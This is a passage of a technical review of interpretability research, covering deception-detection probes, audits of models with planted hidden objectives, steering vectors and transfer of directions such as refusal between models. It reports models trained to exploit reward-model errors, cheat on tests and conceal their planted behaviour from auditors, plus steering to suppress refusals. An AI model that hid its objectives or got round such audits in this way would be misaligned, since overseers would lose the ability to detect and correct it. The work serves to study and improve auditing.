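| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The first probe fails on long inputs because it averages scores over all tokens, so a short attack barely changes the result. If 100 tokens of an attack score +5 each and 900,000 tokens of surrounding code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. Using only the highest scores avoids this, but then any harmless token could raise a false alarm. Scoring short windows of tokens is a compromise between averaging and taking the highest scores. The windowed probe worked on long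 inputs although it was trained only on short ones. Training another design directly on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

No detector was best on every kind of data, and a better way of combining tokens did little to improve detection of attacks disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest overall error by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error are wide. Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini.

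### Targeted probes or better general ones

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each. Ying and colleagues recommend training one detector on data that are as varied as possible. The evidence for the two conclusions conflicts less than it seems. The "universal" probe that gained only 0.032 was trained on a single instruction pair, so its small gain is weak evidence about how a probe trained on many kinds of deception would perform. The joint probe was trained on examples of every threat it was tested on, and a set of targeted probes would also need examples of every threat.

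Where such examples exist, joint training looks like the better default, because each separate probe adds false alarms. If 16 probes each flagged 1% of honest replies and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 15%. Targeted probes are still useful where one label covers conflicting cases, as with the truthful spokesperson. The probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, which shows how much targeted training can improve results.

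Neither approach has been shown to catch a kind of deception that nobody has collected examples of, let alone deception by a model trained to hide it. A convincing test would leave out whole types of deception and fix the instruction pair, layer and threshold before looking at data from those types. Azizian and colleagues came closest to this by leaving out one task at a time.

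## Tests on models with behaviours planted by researchers

Testing a tool for finding hidden behaviour requires a model whose hidden behaviour is already known. Nobody has a list of a commercial chatbot's real tendencies, so if a tool reports that the chatbot secretly favours one country, researchers have nothing to check the report against. If the tool reports nothing, the chatbot may be harmless or the tool may have missed something. Researchers therefore fine-tune a model to have a particular habit, goal or false belief, give it to investigators who don't know what was planted, and compare the investigators' answers with the planted behaviour. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

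In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model and had four teams of people investigate it. Anthropic first taught the model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's replies during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Three of the teams uncovered the objective. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use AI agents as investigators.

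### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method that compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Both models process the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, which have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. At the middle layer, and separately for each of the first five tokens, the method computes

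difference = average over passages of (fine-tuned activations − original activations)

Averaging removes whatever varies from passage to passage. Suppose a model had only two activations, and the differences on three passages were (2.1, 0.3), (1.9, −0.4) and (2.0, 0.1). The average is (2.0, 0), which keeps only the shift from fine-tuning that all three passages share.

Minder and colleagues then turned this list of numbers into words. One technique, Patchscope, gives the model a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "seven → seven", and ends in a placeholder. It replaces the placeholder's activations with a multiple of the difference, and the model continues the pattern with words related to the difference. The simpler logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to the difference. The researchers also used the difference as a steering direction while the fine-tuned model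 answered 20 everyday requests. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the steered model mentioned "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

Finally, an agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. It could also send a few more prompts to both models. Another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. For a model with false beliefs about baking, naming only the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. For comparison, other agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests but could send up to 50 more prompts.

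The test covered 33 models with planted behaviours, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained to hold false beliefs, six to give harmful advice, six to hide a secret word, and one to express a love of cats.

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the lens, 5 more prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens, no more prompts | 82% | 24% |
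| Prompting only, 50 more prompts | 39% | 1% |

Agents with the lens identified the broad purpose more than twice as often and the details over 30 times as often. The second ratio is imprecise because 1% of 165 runs (five per model) would be only one or two successes, but the gap is large. Prompting alone worked well on the secret-word models, whose replies openly revealed the guessing game they had learned.

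### Traces of narrow training

Minder and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to normally trained models. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by keeping a cake-related signal active whatever the text is about. This would be a form of overfitting, or fitting the peculiarities of the training data at the expense of performance on other data.

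To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's. Predictions of the planted documents got worse in all three models. Predictions of ordinary text got better in two of them, as the overfitting explanation implies. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that replacing them along other directions also made its predictions worse, so this part of the test was uninformative.

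Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The agent did about as well when the comparison model was the raw pretrained model, even though the difference then included all of the chat training, so the trace of narrow training was strong enough to obscure any trace of chat training.

Mixing ordinary passages into the training data weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 of them to 40,000 planted documents reduced it substantially, and when 40,000 were added, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But in Llama 3.2 1B the false beliefs also weakened, which may explain part of the drop. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

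### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each behaviour in two ways, because a single way can't show how much a tool's success depends on the training method. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. For each, they trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B on chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour and another on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

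Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when questioned, document-trained models confessed to their planted behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. They therefore trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate cleaned-up replies or by doing this and also penalising replies that confessed. The second method cut confessions to about 2% and 1% respectively. They used both ways of planting and both ways of concealing for each of 14 behaviours, which produced 56 models.

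The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which has the model continue raw text, without the chat format, from many openings written by a second model. Most of the gain came from document-trained models, where success reached 86.6% on those given the weaker concealment training. These models learned their behaviour from raw documents, so a tool that makes them write raw documents suits them unusually well. The tool's lead would probably have been smaller in a suite with fewer document-trained models.

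The five tools that read or change activations also depended on the training:

| Behaviour planted with | Confessions reduced by | Average effect of internal tools on success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Imitation | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Almost none |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | Imitation and penalties | 3.8 points lower |

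On the hardest models (last row), 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A tool can lower success by distracting the agent. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

A low score can also result from the agent using a tool poorly. When the agent had to write its own openings for raw text, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. On a model trained to cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with the agent using it, and the tools might rank differently with a better agent.

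High scores also need checking. A run in AuditBench counts as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses is right, but a real auditor might not know which guess to believe. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a misleading success. Its tool, which describes activation differences in words, often named the right word for models trained on "book". But in Qwen2.5-7B it also mentioned "book" in 40% of its descriptions of models trained on other words.

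### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

Some AuditBench models show their behaviour more strongly than others, which could by itself make them easier to audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours (false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts). They adjusted the training until nearly all models with the same behaviour showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference model's. The 61 models, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, have about a billion parameters each.

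They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The Jacobian lens estimates how a shift at one layer would change the model's last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds the same correction to the Activation Difference Lens to look for backdoors, which are behaviours that a specific trigger sets off.

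The scores still differed widely between training methods. No method was consistently the easiest to read, because the order changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Retraining with the same data in a different order made little difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although they checked this for only one behaviour. Two patterns were fairly stable:

- Models were often harder to read when the researchers worked the behaviour into OLMo's original preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.
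- Models that learned the behaviour from another planted model's replies were much harder to read. Activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the tools partly detect the unnatural style of the planted data, which the second model never sees.

Mixing unrelated data into the training data did not reliably make planted behaviours harder to identify. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, the behaviour was clearly harder to identify after mixing in two, easier in two and about equally hard in four. This conflicts with the advice from Minder and colleagues, although they tested mixing only on false beliefs and with different tools. An auditor can't assume that a model trained on mixed data is a hard test.

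Planting a behaviour can also damage a model, which may make a test too hard instead of too easy. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two cake models that each showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time. On ordinary questions, one responded normally and the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens surfaced words related to the behaviour more often in the one that responded normally. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' suite, the logit lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

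That correlation could reflect the training methods, which affect both quantities. Wang and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from 80 models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They retrained each model on the same rule with preference pairs, and the logit lens tended to improve most where general ability had recovered most. They advise against routinely mixing in chat data and suggest blending the planted model with the original:

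parameters = (1 − q) × original + q × planted

A lower q restores more of the original model's abilities but weakens the behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also calls for more natural test models.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that models had acquired in normal training. An AI investigator looked for unexpected replies, mostly to prompts from real conversations, then edited the prompts to find the cause. This provided a known answer to test the tools against without planting a behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

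A second agent then read the original exchange and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions for either model tested. The result was the same with predictors from three developers, and an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools found none.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tools had helped with planted behaviours because an auditor could look for content that didn't belong. In a model that hides a secret word, for example, the word is active at the start of a reply although nothing in the conversation mentions it. In the Gemma example, the parameter names that caused the error were already visible in the prompt. The auditor needed to know that they caused it, and tools rarely reveal such links. Among the edits that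 changed a behaviour, the tool that describes activations stated the cause explicitly for only 0.6%.

However, this comparison varies the task as well as the model. Auditors of planted models try to find out what a model has learned, while these agents tried to predict whether one edit would change one reply. A tool could be useless for that prediction and still be good for auditing. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering because it would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how many of the outcomes can be predicted at all.

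A good score on planted models therefore supports only the claim that a tool can find behaviours of a certain kind, planted in a certain way in a certain base model. For the Activation Difference Lens, the claim also depends on having access to the model as it was before fine-tuning. Failure on a strongly planted behaviour is often more informative, because narrow training tends to leave obvious traces, but researchers first have to rule out a damaged model and an investigator that misused the tool. Neither result measures the share of naturally arising behaviours that a tool would find. To estimate that share, researchers would need to collect varied natural behaviours, confirm them with experiments like the one on parameter names, and have investigators look for them without hints.

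## Steering directions reused on new prompts, languages and agent tasks

The difference between two averages of activations, which the Activation Difference Lens turns into words, can also change what a model does. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, build steering directions by a popular recipe called contrastive activation addition. Each prompt offers two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour, such as agreeing with a mistaken user. The researchers run the model with each answer filled in, record the activations at the answer's token in one layer, and compute

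v = average over prompts of (a₊ − a₋)

Here a₊ comes from the answer that shows the behaviour and a₋ from the other one. On a new prompt, they add a multiple of v to the activations h at the same layer:

h′ = h + λv

Suppose a layer had only two activations. On three prompts, agreeing with the user gives (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), and correcting the user gives (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so their difference, v, is (3, 0). If a new prompt produces (2, 1), adding −0.5v (λ = −0.5) moves it to (0.5, 1), which is closer to the average for correcting the user.

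Tan and colleagues tried this on 40 multiple-choice datasets in two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose. In several datasets, steering shifted this preference the wrong way on almost half of the inputs, which an average over inputs would hide. Some of the variation came from the answer format. For example, a vector might work better when the target answer was option B, even though the training data had equal numbers of A's and B's.

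They then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were smaller on average. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

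A developer can get some warning of unreliable steering from the training data. In the example above, the three differences (2, 0), (2, 2) and (5, −2) all point roughly the same way as v. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences were closer in direction to their average. Steering was also more reliable when the two sets of activations were better separated along v. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link between separation and reliability across model families. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. They pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a behaviour need not have one correct direction.

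### New datasets and tasks

A direction that works on one dataset may depend on the wording of that dataset's questions. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested this with prompts that contradict facts a model has learned. They compared activations on a plain question, such as one about the capital of France, with activations on the same question after a false statement that the capital is Lyon. Adding the resulting direction makes the model rely more on its memory, while subtracting it makes the model rely more on the prompt.

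They chose the direction and its strength for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, NQ-Swap, and applied both unchanged to four others:

| Test data | Answers from memory, before and after steering | Answers from the prompt, before and after steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NQ-Swap | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| ParaConflict | 15.8% → 83.9% | 81.4% → 90.8% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% → 60.0% | 27.0% → 34.1% |
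| MemoTrap | 66.7% → 75.4% | 30.0% → 53.3% |
| CounterFact | 35.7% → 38.9% | 60.0% → 60.7% |

The direction steered answers both ways on three of the new datasets but had very little effect on CounterFact. CounterFact can be steered, since a direction of the same kind raised the share of answers from memory from 36.0% to 54.4% in a separate comparison. The direction or strength chosen on NQ-Swap probably didn't suit CounterFact.

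Lou and colleagues also used such directions to make four models rely more on retrieved documents, earlier conversation and explicit instructions. On RGB, which supplies deliberately false documents, scores rose by 5 to 20 percentage points. On two instruction-following tests, they rose by 0.4 to 4.3 points, and several gains are within the margins of error. RGB most resembles the original data because its documents also contradict what the model knows. The results are therefore good evidence for a reusable direction for such conflicts, but weaker evidence for a general preference for information in the prompt.

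Style seems to carry over less well. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts designed to bring out a style. The styles were significantly weaker when the same vectors steered summaries and emails. Using as many as four vectors at once weakened the styles further and made the text less coherent, and none of the tested ways of combining them avoided this.

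### New languages

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that contain worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. They averaged the difference in activations between parallel texts in the two languages and added it to the prompt's activations, in most cases only those of the English examples. Across 19 languages, three models and three datasets, this raised average accuracy in every combination of model and dataset. They also swapped the vectors between languages on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, with all vectors scaled to the same size:

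| Vector added in Llama-3.1-8B | Average accuracy, 12 languages |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61.0% |
| The question's own language | 65.9% |
| The most similar other language | 63.6% |
| The least similar other language | 62.1% |
| Random direction | 62.4% |

The most similar language's vector gave about half the gain of the language's own vector, but a random direction gave over a quarter. Only the 1.2-point difference between the two is evidence that related languages share something useful. With about 84 test questions per language, 1.2 points is around 12 questions out of 1,000, so the difference could easily be chance.

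The evidence for transfer between tasks is stronger. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors computed from XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, raised accuracy on MGSM from 73.6% to 77.0%, while vectors computed from MGSM itself raised it to 76.5%. In another test, Kirtane and Huang took the vectors, layers and strengths from a different mathematics dataset. Accuracy on MGSM rose from 63.5% to 65.9%, about 55% of the gain from using MGSM data for all three, which raised it to 67.9%.

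Figurative language is a harder test because idioms differ between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm by contrasting figurative sentences with literal image captions. They then asked four models to continue literal captions in another language. Steering raised the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4% across 408 comparisons. The change was a statistically significant increase in 233 comparisons and a significant decrease in 6.

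In Qwen3-8B, directions built from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, but directions from other languages had almost no effect on Bengali text. Bengali's own directions also did little on Bengali text, so bad directions don't explain the weak effect. Liu and colleagues also averaged the directions from the other languages and found that this average worked at least as well as the target language's own direction. When they removed the shared part from the target language's own direction, the remainder worked worse. These results are better evidence of a shared component than successful transfer alone.

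### The same method in other models

Researchers can also repeat the whole method in each new model, which avoids having to map a direction from one model into another. Srivastav (2026) did this for output language in *Steering the Language Axis*, building new directions in seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. These directions could switch the output language in all seven models.

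The best layers for steering differed by model, language pair and direction of the switch. In Qwen 3.5-2B, layers 17 to 23 worked best for switching from English to Chinese, while many more layers worked for Chinese to English. For English to Spanish, layers 5 to 7 and layers 17 to 21 worked well. A developer who reused a layer number from one setting in another could wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

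Switching to English was easier than switching away from it in all eight comparisons of this kind. When Qwen 3.5-9B was steered towards English, 82.5% of its outputs were in English without heavy repetition. The equivalent figure for Chinese was 6.6%. These percentages cover all the layers and strengths tried, including many bad ones, so they show how widely each switch works across settings, not how often it works at a well-chosen one.

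Output language may be unusually easy to steer. *Steering off Course* tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effectiveness varied substantially.

### From chat to agent work

In agent work, the prompt also contains descriptions of tools, formatting rules and the results of earlier steps. Pinto's finding that Llama-3.1-8B needed more strength there than in chat, and Qwen2.5-7B less, came from measuring whole dose-response curves, which plot the effect of steering against its strength. An invented example shows why one strength is not enough:

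| Strength | Effect in chat | Agent work, if steering needs a fifth more strength | Agent work, if every effect is 35% smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 94% | 89% | 61% |

A developer who tests only strength 5 sees the effect fall from 50% to 33% and can't tell which explanation is right. A higher strength would restore the full effect under one explanation, but no strength would under the other.

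Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve in each setting and compared the midpoints, the strengths that give half of the full effect. He excluded two of the eight cases, including the only one for a sixth model, because a midpoint lay at strengths where the direction no longer clearly differed from random ones. The other six were:

| Model and purpose of steering | Strength needed in agent work, relative to chat |
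| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cause refusals | 21% more |
| Qwen2.5-3B, cause refusals | No clear change |
| OLMo-2-7B, prevent refusals | 31% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cause refusals | 37% less |
| Gemma-3-12B, cause refusals | 38% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prevent refusals | 64% less |

In all five cases where he compared the two explanations, a shift in the strength needed fitted the results better than a uniformly smaller or larger effect. Activations were 9 to 14% smaller in agent prompts in every case he checked. That makes the same vector larger relative to them, which should reduce the strength needed, so it can't explain why Llama needed more. He had also registered a prediction that Gemma would need more strength, but it needed less.

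This is a small study by one independent researcher, and only Llama's results support the claim that the shift goes in both directions. Under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths, Llama's increase is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But the advice to measure the curve again in agent work doesn't depend on Llama, because the other models' strengths changed by very different amounts.

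### Whether steering recreates the model's own computation

If steering puts a model into the state it would naturally reach when doing a task, the effect should carry over to new settings as the task itself does. We have no such reason to expect transfer from a vector that only pushes certain words into the output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested which of these happens.

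They began with an edit that does change the model's state. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and track a hidden value of 0 or 1, then flipped that value inside the model without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the flipped value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar edits elsewhere in the activations. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had not just inserted a fixed answer.

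Next, they tested function vectors, which average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. The tasks were putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. Each prompt contained ten examples with the answers shuffled, so the model could no longer learn the task from them. As a reference, Shih and colleagues copied in the final token's activations from the correctly ordered prompt at the chosen layer and all later layers. The table gives each intervention's effect as a share of that reference:

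| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the activations from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add other directions of the same size as the usual vector | 18% to 67% | −32% to 9% |

At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, so they did not produce the right answer by recreating the model's natural activations at that layer. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the vector for the past tense. Shih and colleagues also changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect still followed the old ones, which would be a problem for anyone reusing the vector with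 a new answer format.

These results cover one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The natural state could also be spread over several layers. Copying one layer would then fail even if steering eventually recreated that state. Not all steering needs such large vectors. Tan and colleagues never added more than 1.5 times the average difference between the two answers.

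Steering can still work through a model's ordinary components. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied steering refusal in three model families. When they prevented steering from changing which earlier tokens the attention heads read from, performance fell by only 8.83%, so steering refusal mostly changes the information that the heads pass on.

### Controls for a claim of transfer

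The most basic control is again a random direction of the same size. In Srivastav's clearest case, steering Qwen 3.5-2B towards Chinese produced text with 99.4% Chinese characters, while a random direction of the same size produced 2.7%. Lou and colleagues compared their direction with one built from a random split of the data, using the same coefficient. This control is weaker unless the two directions have the same length, because averaging cancels most of the difference between two random groups and so tends to leave a short direction.

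Comparing a vector with a random direction can't show whether the vector is specific to its trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits of an agent, including autonomy, tool use and deference to the user. All five mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. A researcher who measured only each vector's intended trait could have mistaken a general increase in activity for separate effects on several traits.

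Tests at several strengths should also include work that the steering is not meant to change. Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 easy science questions while steering it from English to Chinese:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answer | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
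| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering was the best setting when judged only by the language of the output. Moderate steering mainly damaged the format, since 92.5% of the valid answers were correct. Lou and colleagues found a similar side effect on questions that the model had answered correctly without any conflicting text. Steering towards memory should have been harmless there, but it reduced accuracy from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

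The instruction in the table is also a useful comparison because it needs no access to the model's activations. In a separate test of switching from English to Chinese, an instruction alone succeeded 83% of the time, steering alone 90%, and both together 95%.

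## Directions carried from one model to another

So far, researchers either reused a steering direction in the same model or built a new one for each model. Carrying a direction from one model into another is harder, because the 50th number in Llama's activations has no particular relation to the 50th number in Qwen's, and the two models often have different numbers of activations. Translating a direction can work only if the two models organise information in similar ways.

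### Whether models come to represent things alike

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. Researchers test this on matched items, such as an image and its caption. Two measures are common:

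- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of items and compares how similar they are in one model with how similar they are in the other. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Neighbour overlap takes each item's nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many they share. If a caption's three nearest neighbours are items 2, 5 and 9 in one model and items 5, 9 and 11 in the other, the overlap is two thirds. Exact distances don't matter.

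Larger models can get higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. Even random activations have a CKA above zero, and it grows with the number of activations per item. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 32 layers offer 1,024. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and repeating the whole calculation many times:

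calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

Here s is the observed score and t is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. If t is 0.5, an observed score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how close.

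*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts the links that two models share. This measure also rose with capability after the correction. When the linked items also had to be at similar distances, the trend weakened both locally and globally. So the models seem to converge on which items are related, at both scales, and much less on the distances between them.

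Both studies compare vision or video models with language models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that such pairs agree less on each item's few nearest neighbours when the pool grows from 1,024 items to millions, but that agreement between models trained on the same kind of data remains stable. The second result is more relevant to transferring tools between language models.

Similarity scores for pairs of language models vary widely. Armstrong and colleagues report an average CKA of 0.82 between models from different families, compared with about 0.01 when they shuffled the prompts. A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, reports a bias-corrected CKA of about 0.2 for small models from different families and 0.91 for two Llama models. The studies used different models, and Armstrong and colleagues scaled all activation vectors to the same length,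 so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is wide enough that a CKA score is weak evidence without details of how it was measured.

A high score also doesn't show that the shared information affects what the models do. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether its answer to a reasoning problem would be right, then applied the probe to other models. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information from a model's activations changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of its answers. But the probe beat guessing by only about three points, so it may have found very little to remove, and the result is weak evidence that shared information generally goes unused.

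In a baseline comparison, untrained models with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models had 0.612. Much of the similarity may therefore come from the models' architecture rather than from training. To find out whether two models share a mechanism, researchers have to take a tool, such as a direction, from one model and test whether it works in the other.

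### Fitting a map between two models

Armstrong and colleagues did this with 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in all 110 ordered pairs. Their method has four steps:

1. Give both models the same prompts and record the activations at the last token, at the same relative depth in each model.
2. Fit a ridge regression, which finds a matrix W and an offset b such that the target's activations ≈ the source's activations × W + b. It minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ, times the sum of the squared entries of W. The penalty keeps the map from relying on directions in which the data barely vary.
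3. Multiply the source model's direction by W and rescale the result. The offset cancels because the direction is a difference between two averages.
4. Use the result in the target model, and compare it with the target's own direction and with random ones.

One control is to apply the same map to a random direction from the source model. This tests whether the map turns any input into an effective direction.

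The three tools carried from one model to another were a refusal direction, a correctness direction and a sentiment probe. The refusal direction is the average activation for 128 harmful requests minus the average for 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations should make the model refuse harmless requests, and these refusals are easy to count. The correctness direction is the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions, and it is used to pick the answer that scores highest along it. The sentiment probe separates positive from negative reviews.

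The table shows recovery, with the target model's own tool set at 100%. For sentiment it shows accuracy instead, because one target's own probe was too weak to give a stable ratio. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
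| The same plus relevant prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Target's own tool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

A negative figure means that picking answers with the direction was less accurate than picking them by the probability the model gives each one. The refusal results cover 100 pairs because Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful requests on its own, so it could not serve as a target.

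The relevant prompts were harmful and harmless requests, questions with candidate answers, or reviews. The researchers had not used any of them to build or test the tools. For refusal, 16 prompts of each kind were enough. Over 500 runs with different random draws, recovery averaged 102%. It was at least 80% in 97% of runs and 44% in the weakest run. The target in most of the weak runs was Llama-3.2-1B, where the native direction has one of the smallest effects, so the ratio is less stable.

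Armstrong and colleagues used two maps to carry a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B into Llama-3.1-70B, and asked Llama for three jobs related to computer programming. With the map built from ordinary questions, Llama listed the jobs as usual. With the map built from both ordinary questions and relevant prompts, it declined to help, as it did under its own refusal direction.

For refusal, model size mattered as little as model family once the map included relevant prompts. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B had 101% of the native effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. Size did matter on ARC, where correctness directions from the two smallest source models transferred poorly to many targets.

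### The coverage score

The prompts matter so much because a regression learns nothing about directions in which its data don't vary. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let X hold the source model's activations for the map's prompts, with one row per prompt and the averages subtracted, and let Y hold the target's. Ridge regression gives

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Now suppose that the two models really do correspond linearly, so that Y = XA for some matrix A, apart from noise. Substituting XA for Y gives

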